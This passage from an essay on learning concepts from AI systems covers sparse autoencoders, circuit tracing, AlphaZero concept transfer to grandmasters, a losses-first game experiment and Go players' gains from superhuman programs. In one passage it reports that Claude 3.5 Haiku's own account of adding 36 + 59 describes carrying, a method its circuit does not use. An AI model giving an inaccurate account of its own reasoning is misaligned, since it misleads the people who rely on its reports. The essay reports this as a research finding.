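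The case is also about as favourable as possible. The researchers chose a task with an exact rule, and the network solved it with mathematics that people already had, so they could recognise the method, as Born recognised the mathematics in Heisenberg's sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) builds on this work and notes that its Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves, is specific to modular addition.

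A network also isn't guaranteed to learn a short rule, even for this task. Early in training the network had memorised its sums, and a list of memorised answers has no short form. The formula developed gradually alongside the list, and training, which penalised large parameters, then removed the list. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some such pressure towards simplicity.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

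Researchers try to list a language model's features rather than describe it with one formula, because the model has to handle everything from poetry to computer code. Looking for them one unit at a time mostly fails, because a layer seems to hold more features than it has units. It can do this by representing features as directions that are almost at right angles, so a single unit takes part in many unrelated features.

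A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. If x is the list of activations, each feature i first gets a strength:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

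The weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ come from training, and the maximum turns any negative result into zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features' directions dᵢ and a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets the price.

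Suppose a layer has only two activations, with values (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. Both options rebuild (3, 4) perfectly. The penalty is 7λ for using two features and 5λ for using one, so training favours the single feature.

The result is a list of directions without labels. To label a feature, people or another AI model look at the texts that activate it most strongly and guess what those texts have in common. They can test the guess by forcing the feature to a high or low value and seeing how the output changes. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet start describing itself as the bridge.

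Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a division by zero and on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers increased the feature's activation while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they reduced it on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have had without the bug. These tests are stronger evidence than a list of examples because they show that the feature affects what the model does.

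### Dictionary sizes and feature splitting

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of a model. Some features in each dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads).

| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
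| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They argue that a dictionary has to be very large to recover all the relevant features, because language models learn so many concepts.

These figures depend on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose, so they are not counts of a model's concepts. One layer of Claude 3 Sonnet yielded 1 million or 12 million live features depending on that choice. Part of the increase comes from feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. The larger dictionaries also had some new features, such as a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest.

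Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it came up in the text. The researchers estimate that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features. The dictionaries also left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

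A person who spent one minute on each of the 12 million live features, working 2,000 hours a year, would need 100 years to read the whole dictionary. A dictionary with a billion live features would take more than 8,000 years. But most of that reading would be about countries, celebrities and programming syntax, which people already understand. How much people could learn from the machine depends on how many features are both useful and new to them, and we can't infer that number from the size of the dictionary.

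A missing feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for New York State would together pick out New York City. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has features.

### More concepts or more complex ones

A larger model could have more concepts that are each as simple as before, or concepts that each take longer to explain. Having more simple concepts would mainly add to the backlog of things to learn. Concepts that take longer to explain would be worse for the optimistic inference, because earlier ideas were teachable because they could be stated compactly.

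Feature splitting shows growth only in the number of features. A feature for Alcatraz is narrower than one for San Francisco but no harder to understand. All three dictionaries describe the same model, so they can't show that larger models have more concepts.

Some evidence suggests that larger models have more abstract features. Anthropic's earlier dictionary for a one-layer model mostly contained shallow features, such as one that predicts a biology noun after "the" in a text about biology. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for functions in computer code that add numbers, and it was active even when a function only called another function that did the adding. This feature is more abstract than the biology one, but it can still be described in one line.

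These data show many narrow concepts and some abstract ones, but they neither show nor rule out that individual concepts get longer. Olah expected models beyond human level to use more and more alien abstractions. If he is right, the share of features that nobody can label should rise as models get stronger. Testing this would require applying the same method to models of different strengths and counting the features that nobody can label. The dictionaries of 2024 don't provide that comparison.

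### Doubts about the dictionaries

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features are the ones the model uses. In the example with activations (3, 4), two different sets of features fitted perfectly, and only the penalty for using features favoured one over the other. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder, but nobody can run the same check on them because their true features are unknown.

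The labels are also open to doubt. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly, because most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that weaker activations were less specific to the labelled concept, though they argue that the strongest ones matter most for behaviour. They found it harder to measure how often a feature fails to respond to text that fits its label.

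Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request the detector hadn't seen in training. Linear probes, a much simpler method, did better. To make one, researchers collect labelled examples and fit a single direction that separates them. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had at first looked promising.

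These results are discouraging for building a harm detector, but they are less relevant to learning new concepts from a model. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only concepts that somebody already has, whereas a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

A small model that learned the board game Othello represented each square by whether the piece on it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This concept is simple enough to explain in a sentence, but researchers first looked for features that meant "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here", and probes for those features were unsuited to finding it.

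### Circuits

To learn how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers trace circuits, the chains of features that influence one another on the way to an output. Even a perfect dictionary of features wouldn't explain how they interact. In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published circuit diagrams for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. Replacing them with features for another state changed the answer to that state's capital.

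The circuit for 36 + 59 uses two paths. One estimates the sum, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, its written explanation gives the school method of carrying the one, which the circuit does not use. The explanation would therefore teach a person a correct method that differs from the model's own.

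Each path in this circuit has a plain description, although nobody teaches addition this way. But the team said its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful diagrams captured only part of the mechanism. Each diagram also explains just one prompt, whereas the formula for modular addition covers all 12,769 sums. People would have to find what many diagrams have in common before they had a concept to teach.

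### Concepts that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it could report in words. Let h be the activations at some layer. They measured how a small change in h affects the final layer, then averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for each word in the model's vocabulary is then

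scores = U · J · h

where U is the table the model itself uses to turn its final layer into words. The highest-scoring words are those that h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps redirected the answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

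The method can read only a small part of the model's activity. Typically about 25 word directions are meaningfully active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Most features from sparse autoencoders lie outside this part, and many of those relate to grammar and bookkeeping.

Description length gives a rough idea of the difference. Specifying which 300 of 12 million dictionary features are active on one token takes about 5,000 bits, while specifying which 25 words are active from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 330. Neither figure includes how strongly each feature or word is active. A person could take in a list of 25 words at a glance, but not a list of 300 features.

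Much of the reasoning depends on the small part. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge the sentiment of a text about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. This supports the optimistic inference, since the intermediate steps of at least some flexible reasoning correspond to words that people have.

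But many skills don't depend on that part. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a certain width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the active words. Swapping the directions that represent numbers didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line instead, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. So the model could report information that it normally used without words, at least when someone knew to ask for it.

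If the most valuable machine skills work like the line breaks, reading the active words will miss them. A model that predicts protein shapes extremely well might do so through well-practised steps that never involve words. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the readable part scales with model size. Their method finds only concepts with a single-token name, so a concept such as "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. Some lists of words made no sense to them, and they couldn't tell whether these were noise or real content they failed to recognise.

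### Orbits without Newton's law

All these methods assume that the model has learned something worth finding. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested that assumption on the orbit model mentioned earlier, which predicts the paths of planets accurately. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

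Vafa and colleagues gave the model a small amount of new information about forces and looked at how it extrapolated. A model that had organised what it learned around Newton's law should predict other forces correctly after a few examples, but there is no reason to expect this of one that relied on rules of thumb for drawing orbits. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the model's predicted forces, and the resulting formula made no physical sense.

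This is less surprising than it sounds, because Kepler's ellipses describe where planets go without mentioning force, and a model can likewise predict positions without representing force. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on this kind of test were easier to adapt to new tasks that depend on the underlying law. Learning the law is therefore useful, even though training on orbits didn't produce it.

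The test only checks for a law the researchers already know. It can show that a model doesn't extrapolate according to Newton's law, but not what the model does instead. Vafa and colleagues raise that question themselves. The model might use a hundred special cases, or some compact rule that nobody has thought of.

### Whether different networks learn the same features

If every network solved a task in its own way, people would have to start again with each new model. The evidence from modular addition is mixed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that another simple type of network uses about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, or 56 for a clock of 113. Transformers use far fewer. Earlier researchers also found that changing the training settings could produce different circuits. But the paper argues that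 one abstract algorithm underlies these solutions.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures, on modular addition with images in place of numbers. Like Nanda and colleagues' network, the model turned its inputs into waves and combined them with trigonometric identities. Someone who had learned the idea from that earlier network would have a good start on this one, but would still have to work out its details.

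For large models, the best-known claim is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024. They think that as networks get better, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. One of their tests uses pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, do the same for the captions in a language model, and calculate the fraction that overlap. If two of the ten match, the score is 0.2.

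Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, though still well above the chance level of around 0.01 for a thousand pictures. Huh and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gap between the highest score and 1 is noise or real disagreement. Critics add that some similarity scores rise with network size for purely statistical reasons, so part of the apparent convergence may come from the measurement.

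The hypothesis resembles Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but agreement between two networks doesn't show that they agree with people. Such agreement would still make learning from machines easier, because someone who explained a concept in one model could expect to find it in the next. A score of 0.16 is too low to support that expectation.

### Features in protein and genome models

Biology is a better place than everyday language to look for concepts that people don't have. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou reported training sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 single units. Together, the features covered up to 143 concepts. Some also responded to proteins whose database entries lacked the matching label, which gave biologists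 a specific prediction to check.

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, gave comparable results in 2025. One of its features responded both to viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. Those pieces sit in a different part of the genome, so the feature seems to track where the DNA came from and not just its surroundings.

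In both cases biologists could check the features against something other than their own impression of a few examples, but they mainly used concepts biology already had. A feature that matches nothing in a database might be an artefact of the autoencoder or a real pattern that biologists haven't noticed. Microscope AI depends on finding such patterns, but a search for matches with known concepts excludes them along with the artefacts.

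## Experiments that teach machine discoveries to people

The most direct way to test whether people can learn a new concept from a machine is to try teaching them one that only the machine has discovered. Researchers have tried this in chess, with four of the world's best players, and in an online game, with more than a thousand people recruited over the internet.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

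In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for M − H, the part of the machine's knowledge (M) that is not in human knowledge (H). Much of AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with human knowledge. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in the network.

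Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's plans. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and selects one line of play. Whatever the selected line has and the rejected lines lack may be the reason for the choice. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the selected line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of a rejected line. For each concept they solve

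minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here v · z is the concept's strength, which must be at least as high throughout the selected line as in the rejected one. The inequality is reversed if a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. After one move they are (3, 1) on the selected line and (1, 2) on the rejected line, and after two moves they are (4, 3) and (2, 2). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so this example requires the selected line to win by at least 1:

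2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

Adding the two gives v₁ ≥ 0.5, so the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0). The second activation drops out because it was higher on the selected line after two moves but lower after one. Such problems are convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. A computer can therefore solve them reliably, even with thousands of activations.

Schut and colleagues searched two layers near the end of AlphaZero's network. In both, positions from AlphaZero's own games varied in more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). The raw board descriptions showed no such difference, so the extra directions probably came from how the network processed the positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through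 the Prism of Chess*, report a related pattern in a different chess network. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%.

### Two filters

The search produced many vectors that were no use for teaching. Some stood for ideas that players already had, and others applied to only one position.

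To remove these, Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the student learned faster from the concept's positions than from the random ones. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

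The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of main directions in human games. A concept's score is

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 vectors, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

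This score measures how well a set of human games, as represented by AlphaZero's network, covers a concept. It can't show that no player ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept can be new in the kind of position where it applies even if it is closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a later advantage.

### Four grandmasters

The four players all hold or have held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no written explanations, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. Each player worked on different concepts, so the experiment covered 13.

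One concept is to provoke a weakness that matters only much later. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. Black drives it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. Four moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. This exchange leaves White better, but would lose if the pawn were not on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

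An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which doesn't match the counts.

### The small sample and the missing control group

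All four players improved, but getting a few more or fewer puzzles right would change the result. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If the lessons did nothing, and rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. With 8 rises, 2 falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least about 0.32, even if the changes were as uniform as possible. The reported figures would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, and results from the same player aren't fully independent. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

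Nobody took both tests without the lessons in between, a problem that more players wouldn't solve. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random. The players may also have learned something more general from seeing a dozen strange solutions, such as to distrust the natural move and look for an odd one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players at this level are less susceptible because they routinely look for hidden ideas anyway. That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it.

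Galton's regression effect may explain part of the pattern too. The player with the lowest first score gained the most, and the player with the highest gained the least, as one would expect if luck played a part in the first test. But regression doesn't explain why the four improved as a group, since nobody picked them for their low first scores.

The student network's control was training on random AlphaZero positions. Grandmasters could also study random positions as a control, and any extra improvement from the concept positions would then be due to the concepts. Researchers have run controlled teaching experiments on simpler chess. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compares learners who get no explanation of a recommended move, a placebo explanation with no useful content, or an explanation they can act on. Its lessons cover forks and pins, basic tactics that people have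 long known how to teach, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

### Putting the concepts into words

Schut and colleagues' method finds example positions for a concept but doesn't describe it. They described the concept behind the bishop move themselves, roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive ends, and they warn that this description may not capture the whole idea. They also concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. To learn more about the concept, they calculated which human concepts tend to occur with it and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

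*AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that learning from superhuman models is easier than ever because models can now explain their reasoning in English. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested how good such explanations are. They gave language models positions that follow a strong move and positions that follow a weaker one, and asked for properties that distinguish the two groups. The models had to write each property as a short program so a computer could check it on other positions.

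A useful property should hold in new positions where the advantage remains and fail in new positions where it is gone. Press and Golubev also included positions reached after the strong move in which a later mistake had lost the advantage. Many explanations failed on these. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positions shown to the model but was still true after the mistake.

The score for a property is its accuracy on whichever of the three groups it handles worst. When Press and Golubev asked directly for an explanation, the eight models averaged between 3% and 17%. A method that first builds a library of general chess properties and then picks the relevant ones raised the averages to between 17% and 30%. With eight positions in each group, flipping a coin for every position would average about 35% on the same score. Some individual explanations scored well, though, including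 two from direct prompting that reached 87.5%.

Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred those from the new method in 60% of 232 judgements. The uncertainty range is 48% to 71%, so the players may have had no preference. The comparison also didn't test whether players could learn from the explanations. A property can score well on Press and Golubev's measure because it is true of good positions, even if the engine doesn't use it. A player who learned such a property might improve at chess without learning any of the engine's own concepts.

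### A strategy that loses points first

The online experiment had a control group, which the chess study lacked. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine discovery permanently changes what people do only if it is hard for people to find alone, people can learn it and pass it on, and its advantage is visible. They then built a game that met all three conditions.

A player moves ten times through a network of 12 points joined by 30 links. Each link gains or loses points, and new links appear only as the player moves. The short-sighted approach is to take the best link on offer, which can yield 200 points a move. Links worth 400 exist, but the player has to take three losses of 50 to reach them. The best possible totals are

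short-sighted: 10 × 200 = 2,000

losses first: 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

After six moves the short-sighted player is still ahead, by 1,200 points to 1,050. The losing start pays off only from the seventh move.

The machine players were small neural networks that found the better strategy in about five minutes of training. Like the human players, they saw only the links directly ahead of them and settled on the short-sighted approach at first. They had the advantage of playing far more games than a person could in the same time.

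The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half the populations were entirely human. In the other half, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine. They watched that player's moves, repeated them and tried the same network themselves. Then they played four new networks, and the next generation could learn from recordings of their moves. Part of their pay depended on how well the players who learned from them did.

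In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 found the strategy of taking losses, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine to learn from. The strategy lasted through the final generation in 9 of these 15 populations and died out in the other 6. Brinkmann and colleagues count a population as having the strategy if its best player averages more than 2,000 points, so a population could count with only one person using it.

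In the first generation of learners, players in mixed populations averaged about 1,890 points, compared with about 1,480 in human-only populations. By the last generation, the averages were about 1,810 and 1,590. The gap shrank from 405 points to 229, mostly because the human-only populations improved. The mixed populations lost little of what they had learned. The paper calls the nine successes "permanently preserved", but the term covers only four human generations, and a typical participant took under 14 minutes.

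### Failed attempts to teach the strategy

Getting people to learn this strategy took ten rounds of pilot studies, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe in their supplement. In the first round, participants failed to copy the strategy even after watching it. In the second, participants had more time and written instructions, but only 4 of 10 could reproduce the strategy, either in play or in words. More practice and feedback didn't help in the third round, when 2 of 10 partly learned it. In the fourth, more prominent written instructions made no real difference.

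In the fifth round, the researchers simplified the game, and most participants learned the strategy. But some people could also discover it by themselves, so the researchers redesigned the game again and hid the links ahead. They also dropped the requirement to take an exact number of large losses, which people had found hard to follow. The final strategy is to take a loss whenever one is available. In the last pilot, 9 of 20 participants imitated it without a mistake.

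With ten or twenty people in most rounds, the differences between neighbouring rounds could be chance. Still, most participants in the early rounds couldn't use the strategy even with a short statement of it in front of them. It went against their habits, and they had only a few minutes to practise, whereas physics students get months of exercises.

### Simulating discovery and transmission

An experiment can test only one strategy at a time, so Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated the populations with software agents. Each agent used a random strategy, a short-sighted one or the best one, which earned on average 600, 1,400 and 2,200 points, respectively. The simulation varied how likely an agent was to discover the best strategy and how reliably a learner picked it up. Machine agents were 1,000 times as likely as human agents to discover the best strategy.

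The machines raised the final generation's scores only if the strategy was hard for human agents to find but not too hard for the machines. Learners also had to pick it up reliably enough, or it disappeared within a few generations. The machines' effect vanished too when agents learned from a random member of the previous generation instead of the highest scorer they could see, so a discovery had to be visibly better as well as learnable.

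A simpler calculation shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose that everyone in a generation of eight learns from someone who has the strategy, and that each person picks it up with probability q. The chance that at least one person does so in each of four generations is

[1 − (1 − q)⁸]⁴

This is 93% for q = 0.4 but only 11% for q = 0.1. With 80 people in each generation, it is more than 99.9% even for q = 0.1. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise expect larger groups to retain harder discoveries, because a few skilled people can preserve an idea for everyone else.

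This supports the optimistic inference, since a research community can keep a concept that most of its members fail to learn. But at q = 0.1, ten people must study the concept for every one who learns it, so difficult concepts take up more of the field's attention, which limits how many concepts it can absorb.

### The three tests of absorption

| Test | Chess concepts | Losses-first strategy |
|---|---|---|
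| Use in new cases | Probably, for some concepts | Yes, by people in all 15 mixed populations |
| Explain why it works | Players explained single moves, not the shared concept | 39.8% of learners described taking losses deliberately |
| Teach it without the machine | Not tested | Yes, to the final generation in 9 of 15 populations |

In the four later generations of the mixed populations, 2.7% of players mentioned the strategy before watching someone else play, and 39.8% mentioned it afterward. In the human-only populations, 1.9% mentioned it after watching. Three people coded the written accounts without knowing which population each came from, and they agreed closely.

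Participants could describe the strategy without explaining it. A participant who wrote only that one should lose early might have been copying a pattern. Others gave the reason, including one who wrote that three early losses put a player in position to collect 400 points on each of the remaining seven moves. The share of participants who explained the strategy must be lower than 39.8%, but the published coding doesn't separate them from those who only described it.

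The teaching in this experiment was also limited to recordings of players' moves, and nobody passed on the written accounts. The strategy survived for several generations without verbal instruction, so teachers who could talk to their students might have done better.

The grandmasters' comments come close to explaining individual positions. One worked out that a quiet queen move prevented a knight move, defended a pawn, and prepared a pawn advance that the grandmaster called "not natural". But a player could understand each solution separately without seeing the concept that connects them. To show that they had absorbed that concept, the players would have to describe it or teach it to another grandmaster.

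### Selection for teachability

Brinkmann and colleagues simplified their game until people could learn the strategy, and Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn. Neither study's success rate therefore applies to machine-learned concepts in general.

For the chess concepts, the size of this effect is hard to estimate. If 17 of 1,000 vectors pass both filters, and players improve on 8 out of 13 of those, then people might learn 10 or 11 of the original 1,000. Many of the rejected vectors were familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so this doesn't mean that 99% of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people. But some may have been useful concepts that the student network couldn't learn from a few examples, and these matter most for the optimistic inference. The filter may also have removed concepts that people could have learned, since a person and an early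 version of AlphaZero don't learn in the same way. Researchers could test this by teaching grandmasters a random sample of new and useful concepts, including ones that the student network failed to learn.

Schut and colleagues recruited world champions because they expected that only the best human players could learn these concepts. These players already know most of the ideas that make up a new plan, such as a weakened king or a queen sacrifice, so they have less to learn than most people.

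Brinkmann and colleagues needed no experts because the strategy they studied fits in one sentence. It is counterintuitive but simple, and people who learned it had to overcome little besides their dislike of losses. The historical cases were similar in that the core of each strange idea could be stated briefly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn a strange idea from a machine as well as from a person, but it doesn't test concepts that can't be stated briefly. The chess concepts may be of that kind, since nobody has fully stated one, but the evidence that the grandmasters learned them is much weaker.

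## Observations of players and scientists who learn from superhuman systems

In the chess and online-game experiments, researchers helped people by choosing what they would learn. Since 2017, professional Go players have chosen for themselves what to study with programs much stronger than they are, and their game records show how their play changed. Scientists leave less systematic records, but a group in quantum optics has described what it takes to learn from a machine's designs.

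### Better moves after 2017

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and three colleagues, covers more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game.

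A program that plays better than any human can also grade human moves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, define a gap for each move:

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

Here V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move would give a 54% chance and the player's move gives 51%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The 2023 study also compares the moves people played with the program's alternatives, and it counts a move as novel if it doesn't appear in the earlier records.

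Professionals made clearly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. Novel moves became more common, and their link with good decisions grew stronger. The change appears in games from 2018 to 2021. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a separate study that measured the improvement. Decision quality had been fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in under two years at a gain of about two points, with much larger gains for younger players. Two points is a big improvement, since the Korean professionals in the 2020 study lost about 3.5 points per move on average over whole games.

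The measure favours imitation, because the grader is the same kind of program that the players had been studying. But Shin and colleagues also found that winners had smaller gaps than losers, so the gap measures something that helps people win games against each other.

### Seeing moves and seeing evaluations

Professional Go players first saw superhuman play in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They could replay its moves but couldn't query the program. In October 2017 they gained access to Leela Zero, a free program that could evaluate any position and show the replies it predicted to any move.

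Shin and colleagues used this sequence to study what people need from a machine to learn from it. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory, but it fell markedly after Leela Zero appeared. They conclude that players learned from the program's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Leela Zero could show a player that a move lowers the chance of winning from 54% to 51%, and the likely next moves, but the player still had to work out why. Players also got more help, because anyone with Leela Zero could check every move of their own games, whereas AlphaGo left a limited number of games to study. Either the different kind of help or the larger amount could explain why players improved only after 2017.

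The best evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from Korean professionals who were doing military service when the programs came out. They had no access to the programs and didn't improve, while professionals with access did. This makes a general rise in standards an unlikely explanation. However, soldiers presumably also had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, so some of the difference may not be due to AI.

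### How openings changed

Go players have long collected joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that are supposed to leave both sides with equal chances. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight alternating moves of these sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021.

| | Before free programs | Peak afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pattern that later became the favourite | about 0% | 18.7% |
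| Combined share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | 37% |
| Concentration index | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares. If n patterns are equally common, the index is 1/n, so 0.005 corresponds to 200 equally common patterns and 0.05 to 20. By the program's evaluation, the new patterns were also fairer to both players than the old ones. In a few years, professionals had dropped much of what they had played for decades and mostly settled on the same replacements.

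The change looks much smaller in Beheim's *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), which tracks the first two moves of 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. Japanese players had changed their openings far more in the early 1930s, without any machine to learn from.

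These results are compatible. Two moves are enough to identify a family of openings, but they don't show what happens when stones meet in a corner, which is what Choi and colleagues studied. Together, the results suggest that players kept the general plan of their openings and replaced many of the details.

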